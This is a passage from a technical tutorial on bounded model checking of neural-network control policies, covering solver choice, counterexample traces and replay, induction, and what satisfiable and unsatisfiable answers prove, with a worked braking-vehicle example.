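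All three systems have states of only two numbers. Polygons are easy to cut and move in the plane, but in higher dimensions the pieces have many more corners and faces. Aurora's 30 inputs would be far too many for a method that works with polygons. A follow-up, *Bounded Model Checking of Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2020), extended the approach to higher dimensions and reported large speed-ups on three networks from earlier work.

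More recent methods also work step by step, but they replace the exact set with a simpler shape that encloses it. Bound propagation through time uses boxes, and OVERT, the tool for nonlinear dynamics, also computes a range for the state at each step. Boxes take little computation even in many dimensions, but they lose the relationship between distance and speed that the braking example needs at k = 5. Hosseini and colleagues therefore switch to an exact mixed-integer query when the boxes are too loose.

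### Choosing a solver

Zangooei and colleagues ran the queries from their tool diffRL on three solvers that work in different ways: the SMT solver Marabou, the commercial mixed-integer solver Gurobi, and Alpha-Beta-CROWN. Alpha-Beta-CROWN, which won the annual competition for neural network verifiers from 2021 to 2023, computes bounds quickly and keeps dividing the problem until they are tight enough. Each query had a 600-second limit.

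No solver was best on every problem. For CMARS, a policy that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users, Gurobi was the only solver to finish every query on the networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. It began to time out on networks with a third layer. On one of these larger networks, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi. On another, the two found equally many, but Gurobi proved more queries safe. Alpha-Beta-CROWN tended to prove more queries safe than Marabou but find fewer violations.

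For Aurora, all three solvers proved the properties when each input could vary over the middle 70% of its range. Over the full range, only Gurobi finished in time, and it found violations of all three properties. Marabou could not handle the video-streaming policy Pensieve because that network processes its inputs in separate groups. On the larger version of Pensieve, about 60% of the queries solved by either of the other two solvers were solved by only one of them. It therefore makes sense to run several solvers in parallel and take the first answer.

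These results are only a rough guide for unrolled queries. diffRL's paired copies do not follow a trajectory, since the output of one never affects the input of the other. In an unrolled query, errors in the bounds build up from copy to copy, which probably hurts a solver that depends on bounds, such as Alpha-Beta-CROWN, more than it hurts Gurobi. Zangooei and colleagues also found that fixing the winning actions helped Alpha-Beta-CROWN considerably, and a query that leaves the choice of actions open would not have that advantage.

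Alpha-Beta-CROWN also did better when it divided input ranges than when it split on ReLU phases, and this finding may carry over better. In a deterministic system, the starting state determines everything in an unrolled query, so the braking query has only two ranges to divide at any depth. This advantage shrinks if the environment can vary freely, for example in slope or wind, because every step then adds new variables.

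The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of solver. Zangooei and colleagues trained Pensieve in two sizes, with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters. Both achieved nearly the same reward, but the smaller one had about 45% fewer unresolved queries. A smaller policy should help even more when unrolling, which copies the network k times. The share of unresolved queries also varied a lot between training stages of the same network.

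### Learning which unit to split

Solvers normally choose splits by a fixed rule such as polarity. Swisa and Katz instead used reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses them inside Marabou. At each step of the search, the program receives the current range of every unit, several scores from existing rules, and the depth of the search tree, then picks a unit and a phase. Its penalty depends on how much of the tree below that split the solver had to search, so a split that quickly rules out many cases incurs almost no penalty.

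Training the program from scratch did not work, so it first learned to imitate existing rules and then to improve on them. This training took about two hours and used roughly 5% of the available queries. The program was tested on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of one hour per query.

| Rule for choosing splits | Average time, safety queries | Timeouts, safety queries | Average time, robustness queries |
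|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 693 s | 23 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 771 s | 27 | 349 s |
| BaBSR (estimates how much a split tightens the bounds) | 776 s | 25 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-Impact (favours units whose past splits helped most) | 1,347 s | 63 | 750 s |

Swisa and Katz report time savings of 6% to 56% for the learned rule. The 56% is relative to Pseudo-Impact, by far the slowest rule tested. Compared with polarity, the fixed rule with the lowest average time, the learned rule saved about 10% on the safety queries and 6% on the robustness queries.

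Bounded model checking seems a natural use for this, since the loop over k produces many similar queries about one policy. But the program chooses among the units of a network of a given size, and each increase in k enlarges the network by another copy of the policy. Swisa and Katz leave transfer between networks of different shapes to future work. A version for unrolled policies could perhaps score each unit by its position in the original network and its copy number, so that experience from k = 5 would still be useful at k = 6.

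### Reusing what earlier queries ruled out

A solver can also save *conflicts*, which are combinations of phases that it has shown to have no solution. Solvers usually discard conflicts at the end of a query. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) changed Marabou to keep them. In later queries, a SAT solver compares the phases chosen so far with the stored conflicts. It can then reject a whole branch of the search or work out that another unit must have a particular phase.

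This was most effective when the solver divided a hard query into smaller input regions. On 491 queries about a controller for docking spacecraft, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.9-fold speedup. In a search for the largest disturbance that an image classifier can tolerate, the speedup was 1.35-fold. A few conflicts can be enough to save time. The solver recorded an average of about eight per spacecraft query, and these led to fewer than two rejected branches or fixed phases.

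Elsaleh and colleagues prove that reuse is safe if the later query has the same network and its input and output conditions are at least as strict. A smaller input region meets this condition. Raising k does not, because it adds a copy of the policy network and allows a bad state in one more place. Some conflicts remain valid anyway, depending on which constraints the solver used to derive them:

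| Constraints behind the conflict | Valid at depth k + 1? | Valid if moved to later copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network and T only | Yes | Yes |
| Policy network, T and I | Yes | No |
| Any that include B, in a search for a bad state | Not in general | No |

The top two rows hold because the first k states of any longer run form a run of length k. A phase combination that is impossible in the shorter run is therefore impossible in the longer one. In the braking example, the first unit can never be active because every run starts at distance 8 or more. This conflict depends on I, so it holds for the first copy at every depth but not for later copies, whose units become active.

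Conflicts that depend only on the policy network and T are more useful because they apply anywhere in the run. For example, the braking unit cannot be inactive, then active, then inactive again in three consecutive states. If it is inactive at distance d and active at the next distance d′, then d ≥ 7 and d′ ≤ 7. The distance after that is 2d′ − d − 1, which is at most 6, so the unit must still be active. A solver that finds this conflict in copies 1 to 3 can also rule it out in copies 2 to 4, and in each later group of three consecutive copies.

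Reusing conflicts that depend on B at a larger k can produce wrong answers. At k = 5, neither phase of the third unit leads to a bad state, so the solver might record both phases as conflicts. If it kept them for k = 6, the third unit would have no phase left, and the solver would return UNSAT for a query that has solutions. The solver can still reuse the k = 5 result by adding the constraint d > −1 for the first five states. This is safe because the UNSAT answer at k = 5 proved that the constraint holds for every run.

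For bounded liveness with l fixed, all conflicts remain valid when k increases to k + 1, because the increase only adds conditions. In a lasso query, the increase changes which state is final, so conflicts that rely on the final state matching an earlier one are no longer valid.

To apply these rules, the solver needs a record of which constraints led to each conflict, but Elsaleh and colleagues store only the phases. A simple fix could be to test each conflict again without B and keep it only if it still has no solution, although these extra tests take time. The bounds on the state also have to stay the same or become narrower. In the whiRL version of the braking example, distances had to lie between −20 and 20, which is too narrow at k = 8. A user who widens these bounds must also discard every conflict that relied on the old ones.

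## Reading a counterexample trace

When the solver answers SAT for the braking query at k = 6, it returns 30 numbers, two for each of the six states and three for each copy of the network. A mixed-integer solver also returns its binary variables. To turn this list into a trace, the user picks out the distance, speed and action of each copy and puts the copies in order. The user then evaluates the bad-state predicate B on every state, starting with x1, to find the first bad state. This check is needed because the query only requires a bad state somewhere in the trace, and anything after the first one is irrelevant.

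One solution of the braking query is this run:

| State | d | v | ReLU input z | ReLU phase | Action a | Bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 10 | 1 | −3 | inactive | 1 | no |
| x2 | 9 | 2 | −2 | inactive | 1 | no |
| x3 | 7 | 3 | 0 | either | 1 | no |
| x4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | active | −2 | no |
| x5 | 0 | 2 | 7 | active | −6 | no |
| x6 | −2 | −4 | 9 | active | −8 | yes |

The vehicle speeds up three times, the last time at distance 7 with speed 3. When it first brakes, it is 4 units from the wall and moving at speed 4. It reaches the wall at speed 2 and is 2 units past it one step later. In x3 the ReLU input is exactly 0, so both phases satisfy the constraints and the solver may report either. The last action, −8, affects no state in the trace.

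Traces from published policies take more preparation to read, because the inputs are usually rescaled. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) checks policies that steer the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, towards a target. All inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a change of 1/12 in the angle input means a turn of 30 degrees. If a policy's input includes a history, as with the congestion controller Aurora, printing only the newest entry of each state also helps, because the other entries already appear in the previous state.

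### Replaying the trace

The values solve the query, but the query may not match the real system. A replay tests whether it does:

1. Check that a real run can start in x1.
2. Run the real network on each state xi and compare its action with ai.
3. Put a simulator in each state xi, apply ai and compare the result with xi+1. If the query has free variables, such as the slope of the road, the simulator must use the values from the trace.
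4. Start the simulator in x1, let the real network choose every action, and check the requirement on the resulting run.

Steps 2 and 3 return to the values in the trace each time, so one mismatch does not cause others and the user can see where the first one occurs. In step 4, small differences can add up. The trace in the table passes every comparison, and the replayed run ends at distance −2, so the failure is genuine.

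The results fall into four groups:

| Outcome | Network's actions | Simulator's next states | Run from x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine failure | Match | Match | Breaks the requirement |
| Environment too loosely modelled | Match | Clearly differ, though the step obeys T as the user intended it | Often keeps the requirement |
| Encoding error | Match or clearly differ | Often clearly differ, in a step that breaks the intended T | Often keeps the requirement |
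| Rounding difference | Differ in the last digits, or switch between almost tied actions | Differ in the last digits | Can go either way |

The braking query that omitted the link between action and speed has an encoding error. Its trace went from (5, 3) to (2, 4), which requires an action of +1. The real network and its copy in the query both output −1 at (5, 3), so step 2 finds no mismatch. The error appears only in step 3, when the simulator goes to (2, 2) instead.

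If step 2 finds a clear mismatch, the problem is with the network or its inputs. The user may have loaded the wrong weights, forgotten to rescale the inputs or listed them in the wrong order. The trace may also come from a retrained ReLU version of a policy that has tanh units in the real system.

### Spurious traces

Loose transition constraints, such as linear bounds in place of a sine, can produce a spurious trace. Each step satisfies the constraints the user meant to write, but the solver has picked values between the bounds that the sine itself would not give. Users usually tighten the bounds around the values in the trace and solve again.

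Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, automate part of this. They train a neural network to imitate a simulated physical system and search the network for violations. These may be spurious, so their tool runs each one on the original system. If the run does not reach an unsafe state, the tool adds a constraint that excludes this counterexample and searches again, until it finds a real violation or runs out of time. If the constraint excludes only one point, the solver can return a neighbouring point next. Correcting T removes all traces that depend on the same impossible step.

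whiRL 2.0, a tool by Amir and colleagues, can ignore inputs that the user considers irrelevant, but this can lead to spurious traces. When the simplified query produces one, the tool goes back to the full query.

### Rounding differences

Rounding matters most when a trace lies close to a threshold. The start (9, 0.5), the middle of the initial set, leads to d6 = −1, which only just counts as bad. A solver that tolerates errors of a millionth could also return d1 = 8.9999996 with the same speed. That start actually leads to d6 = −0.9999992, so the replayed run satisfies the requirement. A slightly faster start, slightly farther from the wall, can confirm that a real violation exists. For example, (9.2, 0.6) leads to d6 = −1.2, which is too far past the threshold for rounding to change the result.

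When a policy chooses from a list of actions, rounding can change its choice if two scores are almost equal, and the rest of the run then diverges. The same weights can also give different results on different machines. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) misled verifiers by constructing networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations. They were studying safety proofs, but these differences affect replays too, so a replay should use the software and hardware of the deployed system.

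Amir, Corsi and their co-authors avoided near-ties by requiring the winning score to exceed the others by a margin. For single decisions, they set the margin at the 75th percentile of the gaps between the best and second-best scores sampled in ordinary runs. For queries over several steps, they divided that margin by the number of steps. The violations they found are therefore unlikely to be rounding effects. But most of the robot's ordinary decisions have a gap smaller than the single-step margin, so the solver could also have missed many real violations.

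### When the simulator is wrong

When the model and the simulator disagree, either could be wrong. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) examined a network that drives a car on a simulated highway. They first used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove which actions keep the car from hitting the one in front, then searched for inputs where the network picks any other action. Each counterexample is a single decision, but they replayed the counterexamples as whole runs in the simulator.

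Before the search, they had found that "brake" meant different things in the written specification and the simulator. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. The simulator's default setting instead lowered a target speed by 5, and a separate controller adjusted the car's speed towards that target. A car at speed 10 with a target of 20 would therefore accelerate to 15 when the network chose "brake". In a replay, this would show up in step 3 as matching actions with different next states. They trained a new network on direct braking and acceleration before verifying anything.

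The search returned 14,917 regions of inputs where the new network acts unsafely, each with one representative input. Starting the simulator from these inputs produced 538 crashes, or 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. The other counterexamples may still be real, because an unsafe action may do no harm while the front car keeps going, and the simulator's cars rarely brake hard. Before dismissing a trace as spurious, the user should check whether the simulator can produce the environment's behavior in it.

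Some crashes were simulator errors. For a second network, 181 crashes in ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking front car happened even if the network's car made an emergency stop, which had been proved safe. The simulator approximates continuous motion in small time steps, and when Prebet and colleagues made the steps smaller, the emergency stops no longer ended in crashes. In almost all of these cases, the action the network chose still led to a crash.

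They treated their model as correct and the simulator as faulty throughout, partly because a written specification supported them. They acknowledge that this is not always right. The strongest check is to replay the trace on the real machine. Amir, Corsi and their co-authors did this with a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that policies with violations behaved badly there too.

### The last action that could have helped

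A genuine trace shows where a run fails, but the decisive mistake usually comes earlier. To find it, the user can work backwards through the trace and check at each state whether a different action would still have prevented the failure.

In x5 the vehicle is at the wall with speed 2, so the next distance is −2 whatever action the network chooses. In x4 the distance and speed are both 4. The next distance is 0 for any action, and the one after that is −(4 + a4), so any action below −3 would have avoided the bad state. The network chose −2. x4 is therefore the last state in which an action could have helped, if the brakes are strong enough.

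A much smaller correction would have been enough in x3, where the network chose a3 = 1. If the network still chooses every later action, d6 equals −2·a3, so any a3 below 1/2 keeps the vehicle out of the bad states. Braking too weakly at distance 4 is therefore only part of the problem, and speeding up at distance 7 with speed 3 is easier to correct.

On a larger system, a solver can do this search. The user fixes the trace up to some state, replaces the network's later actions with free variables within the machine's limits, and checks whether the requirement can hold to the end. The environment's choices should keep their values from the trace. Otherwise the solver could avoid the failure by choosing an easier environment, such as a flatter road. Prebet and colleagues used a simpler version that replaced the network's choices with full braking. For their first network, this would have prevented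 all 538 crashes in ordinary traffic.

### From one start to a failing region

The trace from (10, 1) shows that this start fails. Fixing every ReLU to its phase in the trace makes the query linear, which shows which other starts fail in the same way.

In the braking example, only the phase of the unit in x3 can vary. If it is inactive, the failing starts form a triangle with corners (9, 0.5), (10, 0.5) and (10, 1), covering 12.5% of the initial set. If it is active, they form a second triangle with corners (9, 0.5), (9.5, 1) and (10, 1), covering another 6.25%. Together, the triangles make up the failing region derived from the query, v ≥ 0.5 and d ≥ 8.5 + v, which is 18.75% of the initial set.

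The start (8, 1) is outside this region, even though it is the nearest and fastest one. It would be the natural choice for a single worst-case test, but a six-state simulation from there would have missed the fault. The middle of the initial set, (9, 0.5), is just inside the region.

Large networks have too many phase combinations to list, so the user can work with simple boxes of starting states instead. If the solver finds a violation with the original query, this shows only that at least one start in the box fails. To show that all of them fail, the user asks for a run that starts in the box and satisfies the requirement. If this query is unsatisfiable, every start in the box fails. For the braking vehicle, the box with d in [9.5, 10] and v in [0.5, 1] passes this test, and a binary search on its sides can find how far the box can be extended.

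Earlier checks of the job scheduler DeepRM had produced individual cases in which it failed to wait even though the machines were full. In whiRL 2.0, Amir and colleagues proved that, with identical jobs in the queue, DeepRM always scores starting the second job higher than waiting, however busy the machines are. The counterexamples were therefore "not outliers, but rather the general case", which a single trace could not have shown.

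Several traces together can also show what a policy responds to. Amir and colleagues trained multiple Aurora policies to similar average rewards. For some, violations appeared only when the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest, while for others the absolute values mattered. A user who had seen only one trace from one of these policies could easily have guessed the wrong cause.

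### Which trace the solver returns

Two solvers can return different traces for the same query, and so can one solver with different settings. Any solution answers an ordinary satisfiability query, so the solver stops at the first one it finds. That solution depends on the order in which the solver splits the cases and on how it solves the linear problem within each case.

Many linear solvers return corners of the feasible region. In the braking example, three of the failing region's four corners, (9, 0.5), (10, 0.5) and (9.5, 1), lead to d6 = −1, and the fourth, (10, 1), leads to −2. The trace in the table happens to be the worst one, but the query did not require it. A mixed-integer solver can find the worst trace directly if the user sets d6 as the objective to minimise.

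The solver also has no information about how often each start occurs. If starts are spread evenly over the initial set, 18.75% of runs fail within six states, but almost none do if vehicles nearly always start at speeds below 0.5. Estimating the real failure rate requires recorded starts or a simulation with realistic ones. The same caution applies to policies that sample their actions in use. Amir, Corsi and their co-authors checked such policies as if they always took the best-scoring action. They note that this can show whether a violation is possible but not how likely it is.

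The user can ask for a trace that is easier to interpret. Lowering k until the answer becomes UNSAT gives the shortest one, which for the braking vehicle has six states. Tighter bounds on the start can rule out rare situations, and a mixed-integer solver can look for the failing start closest to a typical one. If the middle of the initial set is typical, that search returns (9, 0.5) itself and the run

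(9, 0.5), (8.5, 1.5), (7, 2.5), (4.5, 3.5), (1, 2), (−1, −3)

Translating the input values in a trace into the situation they describe helps the reader judge whether a violation matters. Zangooei and colleagues tested CMARS, a policy that allocates radio capacity, and found a case where changing the inputs by 0.001 raised its choice from 3 units to 29 out of 30. The inputs described a quiet network with little traffic and few devices. Such conditions are ordinary, so measurement noise could cause the jump in practice.

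### Traces that end in a loop

To read a lasso trace, the user finds the earlier state xj that equals the final state xk. The states before xj occur once, and those from xj to xk−1 repeat.

The Turtlebot policies produced two kinds of loop. In one, the robot turns right and then left, and its sensors then give the same readings as before. In the other, it makes twelve 30-degree turns in the same direction and returns to its original heading. The policy is deterministic and the obstacles don't move, so the robot repeats the same turns forever and never reaches its target.

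If the environment is nondeterministic, a lasso shows only that the loop can continue, because the environment's choices would have to repeat too. For Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues found a loop at k = 2, in which x2 equals x1. The network conditions look excellent in both states, yet Aurora lowers its sending rate. The rate is not part of the state, so the state can repeat while the rate falls to its minimum. On a real connection, the loop continues only as long as the measurements stay the same.

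Small changes can also break some loops. In one simulation, the Turtlebot was stuck turning right and left, but it reached the target in an almost identical scene with one more obstacle. The braking vehicle can leave its standing state, distance 6 and speed 0, after a tiny disturbance, because every step near this state multiplies the deviation in distance and speed by √2. A vehicle that starts at distance 6.001 with speed 0 is more than one unit away from the standing state after 20 steps. Replaying several rounds of a loop with a little noise added shows whether it would last in practice.

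### Using the trace

The most direct use of a genuine trace is to write an *overriding rule*, which replaces the network's action in certain situations. In the braking example, the easiest correction was to stop speeding up in x3, where the speed was 3. The failing starts reach x3 at speeds from 2.5 upwards, and a rule that applied only at speed 3 would miss most of them, so a suitable rule forbids speeding up at 2.5 or more. With this rule in the transition relation, the query at k = 6 is unsatisfiable. The rule also affects every later state, so the user has to solve the queries at greater depths again.

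Prebet and colleagues derived their rules from the safety proof instead of individual traces. One version, called a *shield*, picks the network's highest-rated action among those the proof allows. When the front car made an emergency stop, the network alone crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs. With the shield it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

The user can also train the policy further on the states from the trace or on similar situations. Prebet and colleagues suspected that their first network had seen too few emergency stops, so they made these stops much more common in training. The new, smaller network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car. Verification still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and replaying them produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic. A retrained policy should therefore be tested on the old traces first and then verified again.

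More training of the same kind may not help. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora after each of its seven training episodes and found that the properties it violated at the end had failed after every earlier episode too. They suspect that the reward was the cause, because it heavily penalised some kinds of bad behaviour but not others.

If a trace is spurious, the transition relation in the environment model needs correcting. The user can then test the correction with the old trace. With the trace's values fixed and the property left out, the solver should now return UNSAT, while recorded real runs entered the same way should still be satisfiable.

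Sometimes the trace is real and the behaviour is acceptable, which means the property was wrong. Zangooei and colleagues suggest narrowing the input ranges when a counterexample is uncommon or even shows desired behaviour. Each such change shrinks the set of situations that a later UNSAT answer covers, so it needs a reason based on the system itself, not just an inconvenient trace. For instance, Aurora's latency ratio can never be below 1, which justifies excluding smaller values.

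## What an unsatisfiable answer proves and what it cannot

Unlike a satisfiable answer, an unsatisfiable one comes with no run to replay, so it is easy to overestimate what it proves. UNSAT at depth k means that no k-state run of the modelled system from I contains a bad state. If every state has a successor, as in the braking example, then no run from I, of any length, has a bad state among its first k states.

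For the braking vehicle, an UNSAT answer at k = 5 covers every starting state in the rectangle, but only the first five states of each run.

If some runs can end early, an unsatisfiable answer at k = 5 does not rule out a bad state in a shorter run. A run that ends in a bad third state has no fifth state, so the query at k = 5 doesn't include it. Raising k one step at a time finds such a run at k = 3.

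### Thirty-two safe states and then a crash

Suppose the braking vehicle always starts at (8, 1), so the set I contains only that state. The run from there touches the wall in its fifth state and then reverses. The query is unsatisfiable for every k up to 32 and satisfiable at k = 33.

| State | d | v | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 8 | 1 | The run starts |
| x3 | 5 | 3 | The policy brakes for the first time |
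| x5 | 0 | −2 | The vehicle is at the wall and already reversing |
| x7 | 10 | −12 | It reverses at its highest speed |
| x19 | 88 | 0 | It stops, farther away than ever before |
| x32 | 10 | 13 | It is back near the wall, still speeding up |
| x33 | −3 | 14 | It is three units past the face of the wall |

The policy's action does not depend on speed, so it keeps pushing the vehicle backwards for as long as the wall is close. By x7 the vehicle is 10 units away and reversing at speed 12. From then on the action is 1 in every state. The vehicle needs twelve steps to stop, then returns through the same distances, gaining speed. At x32 it is 10 units from the wall and moving at speed 13, and one step later it has jumped over the entire zone in which the policy brakes.

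The last state in which the vehicle could have prevented this is x31, at distance 22, where any action below −1 would have been enough. This fault differs from the one the solver found at k = 6 for the start (10, 1), where the vehicle braked too late and too weakly. Someone who stopped at k = 32 would have had 32 correct answers in a row and no sign of the crash.

These queries are easy when there is only one initial state, because every ReLU phase is known in advance. With a realistic initial set, checking the 32 transitions of a 33-state run could take decades, judging by how fast run times grew for the spacecraft-landing policy that Hosseini and colleagues checked.

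### A safe policy that the loop never clears

Raising k after every UNSAT answer can also fail to prove that a safe policy is safe. With the policy a = −v in place of the braking policy, the next speed is v − v = 0, so the vehicle moves once, by at most 1 unit, and then stands still at a distance of 7 or more. It is safe forever, but the procedure never stops, because each UNSAT answer covers one more state and leaves infinitely many uncovered.

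*Induction* settles this case with two steps. The first two states of any run are not bad, as the query at k = 2 confirms. If a run reached a bad state, the first one would therefore come directly after two states that are not bad. So the user asks for three consecutive states, starting anywhere and not just in I, of which the first two have d > −1 and the third has d ≤ −1. None exist, because the second state has speed 0, so the third has the same distance as the second. One step would not have been enough, because the one-step query allows a vehicle at distance 0 with speed 50, which occurs in no run and is not yet bad but will be in the next state. In whiRL 2.0, Amir and colleagues alternate such induction queries with bounded ones.

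### Which properties a bounded check can settle

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the bounded problem is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the right answer. They also prove that the unbounded problem is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists for it. Both results concern systems that can be described by finitely many linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", such as ReLU policies in a piecewise-linear environment.

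The proof for the bounded case breaks any requirement about a fixed number of steps into statements such as "after i steps, this linear inequality holds". A mixed-integer solver can decide each statement, since the number of variables grows only in proportion to i.

When the number of steps is unbounded, no general method can determine whether a system with piecewise-linear updates of exact numbers ever reaches a bad state. Such updates can simulate any computer program, so the method would also determine whether a program ever reaches a given line, which is known to be impossible. The difficulty lies entirely with safe systems, because any reachable bad state can be reached in a finite number of steps, and an exact solver with unlimited time would find it.

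The result differs for requirements of other forms. Hosseini and colleagues tabulate four forms from *linear temporal logic*, a standard language for requirements about time, and three methods, which are plain bounded checks, searches for a lasso, and invariants. An *invariant* is a set of states that contains every initial state and that no transition leaves, so any property that holds in every state of the set always holds.

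| Requirement | What can prove it | What can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Always P | Invariant | Bounded check |
| Eventually P | Bounded check | Lasso, invariant |
| Q until P | Bounded check | Bounded check, lasso, invariant |
| P, released by Q | Bounded check, invariant | Bounded check, lasso |

A finite run that reaches a bad state refutes an "always" property, but no finite run can prove one. A bounded check can prove an "eventually" property. If no run from I can go k states without reaching a good one, every run reaches a good state within its first k states. In the braking example, the query for a run that has not reversed within seven states is unsatisfiable, which proves that every vehicle eventually reverses. Refuting an "eventually" property requires an infinite run that never reaches a good state, so it takes a lasso or an invariant that contains no good state.

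The two remaining forms are easy to confuse. "Q until P" means that Q holds in every state before P first becomes true, and that P does become true. "P, released by Q" means that P holds up to and including the state in which Q first becomes true, or forever if Q never does. In the run from (10, 1), the vehicle first reverses in x6, at distance −2. "Distance above −1 until reversing" is true of this run because it does not restrict the distance in x6, but "distance above −1, released by reversing" is false because it does.

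An entry in the table means the method can settle some requirements of that form, but it may still return no answer on a particular system.

### Cart Pole and Pendulum

Hosseini and colleagues searched for both violations and invariants on standard control tasks with recurrent policies. In Cart Pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The "always" requirement was that the pole's angle stay within a given limit and the cart stay within one unit of the centre. They ran the two searches together, up to a depth of 9, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

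| Policy | Limit 4.5° | Limit 6° | Limit 9° | Limit 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 units | Violated, 2.7 s | Violated, 2.3 s | Violated, 2.0 s | Violated, 2.3 s |
| One layer of 32 units | Invariant found, 41.3 s | Timeout | Ended after 7,571.2 s | Timeout |
| Two layers of 16 units | Invariant found, 9.8 s | Invariant found, 5.3 s | Invariant found, 9.3 s | Invariant found, 11.7 s |

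The top row shows what bounded checking does well. The result in the bottom row required invariants, because no number of UNSAT answers would have proved that the pole stays up indefinitely.

In the middle row, the proof that the pole never exceeds 4.5 degrees also proves that it never exceeds 6, 9 or 18, so the two runs that timed out were unnecessary. The run for 9 degrees ended at depth 8 with no invariant marked. Unless the mark was omitted by mistake, that would mean a violation under the paper's algorithm, which would contradict the proof.

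Three of the four proofs in the bottom row are also hard to reconcile with the text. They rest on what Hosseini and colleagues call a maximal invariant, found at depth 1. The algorithm finds one by starting from the set of all states and applying the transition until all the remaining states meet the requirement. At depth 1, either every state meets it or every state does so one step later. But in the text, the cart can be anywhere within 4.8 units of the centre, while the requirement is that it stay within 1 unit. The experiment presumably used a smaller state space than the one described.

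The Pendulum task has an "eventually" requirement that, from every allowed start, the free end must at some point rise to within a given tolerance of its highest position. Up to a depth of 20, a bounded check could prove this or a lasso could refute it. Propagating bounds from step to step settled none of the twelve queries, so all of them needed the slower mixed-integer method. For the policy with two layers of 10 units, one query took 8,626 seconds and the other three timed out. The smallest policy, with a single layer of 10 units, had the quickest queries, but Hosseini and colleagues report that it performed worst. The requirement is also weaker than the task, because a pendulum that swings through the top and falls down the other side meets it.

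Both tasks involve trigonometric functions, which the queries only approximate. A proof for all time therefore applies to the approximation, and small errors in each step can add up over an unlimited number of steps.

### When a bounded check is a complete proof

Bounded checks can prove an "always" requirement in a few special cases. The simplest is a task with a fixed length. If the vehicle switched off after five states, UNSAT at k = 5 would cover everything it ever does. Amir and colleagues say the first version of whiRL could prove requirements only under assumptions of this sort. But real episodes tend to be long. A ten-minute video in four-second chunks takes 150 decisions, so a query about the whole video would need 150 copies of the policy network.

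Finite systems also have a depth at which checking can stop. Each reachable state has a shortest path to it from I. If the longest of these shortest paths has r transitions, every reachable state can be reached in a run of at most r + 1 states, so UNSAT at every depth up to r + 1 is a full proof. The number of states is always a safe upper limit on this depth, since a shortest path never visits a state twice. For the three-bit shift register with which Biere and colleagues introduced the method, that limit is 8.

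The braking vehicle has infinitely many possible states, but from a single start it may visit only finitely many. One example is the start (8, 1) with the overriding rule that prevented the crash at k = 6, which forbids the vehicle to speed up at speeds of 2.5 or more. The run is the same as before up to x22, where the vehicle is at distance 85 with speed 3. With the rule, it now holds that speed, so it comes back slowly enough to brake. It reaches distance 0, reverses out to 92, returns, and in x96 is at distance 5 with speed 3, exactly as in x3, so the run repeats from there. The run has 95 different states, none with a negative distance, so UNSAT at k = 95 proves that this start is safe forever.

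This depends on having one starting state and no outside influences. With the whole rectangle of starting states, we have no reason to expect the set of reachable states to be finite. A program that stores distance and speed as two 32-bit numbers has finitely many states, but the limit is then 2^64, or about 18 quintillion, which is too large to be useful in practice.

The third case is the most useful for published policies. If the initial set I contains every state, as Eliyahu and colleagues chose for Aurora, k = 1 is enough to prove or refute a requirement about a single decision. UNSAT then means that the policy chooses no bad action in any state, so no run contains one.

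Zangooei and colleagues likewise note that when they check a property over a whole range of inputs, the result holds for every trajectory that leads to an input in that range. The one-step check of the braking policy was a proof of this kind. It showed that a ≤ −1 whenever the distance is between 0 and 5, and this holds at every step of every run, including the one that crashes at k = 33.

"Eventually" requirements need more copies of the network but follow the same idea. Drop the initial condition and ask for k consecutive states, none of them good:

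T(x1, x2) ∧ ... ∧ T(xk−1, xk) ∧ ¬G(x1) ∧ ... ∧ ¬G(xk)

- Suppose this query is unsatisfiable.
- Cut any infinite run into blocks of k states.
- A block without a good state would be a solution, so every block contains a good state.

Good states therefore keep occurring for as long as the run lasts, which is a stronger property than the original requirement. With the initial condition, the argument covers only the first block, but it still proves that a good state occurs at least once. Amir and colleagues omitted the initial condition in their proofs about Aurora.

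If the query is satisfiable, the result is inconclusive, because a good state may come right after the k bad ones. A larger k might give a conclusive answer, but sometimes no k will. For example, if the property requires the braking vehicle to reverse eventually, the solver can start it at distance 6 with speed 0, where it stands still, so the query without the initial condition is satisfiable at every depth.

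Allowing every state as a starting state works much better for requirements about actions than for requirements about positions. The braking query, for example, is then satisfiable at k = 1, because the solver can start the vehicle behind the wall.

### When the solver's answer is wrong

So far, we have assumed that an UNSAT answer is correct and that the query describes the real system, but either assumption can fail. An over-tight bound can leave a query with no runs, so the model should also be solved without the property to check that some run exists. In the whiRL version of the braking example, the distance bounds exclude the run from (8, 1) once k reaches 8, so a solver would return UNSAT for this start even at k = 33.

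Rounding in the solver can produce a false violation or hide a real one. Suppose the vehicle starts with d in [8, 9] and v in [0, 0.5]. At k = 6, only the corner (9, 0.5) fails, with d6 = −1. A solver that calculates −0.9999999 as the smallest possible d6 would miss this violation and return UNSAT.

Earlier editions of the annual competition for neural network verifiers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small amount, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Relaxing the constraints can turn an unsatisfiable query into a satisfiable one, so two tools with opposite answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the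 organisers don't use the counterexample against tools that answered UNSAT.

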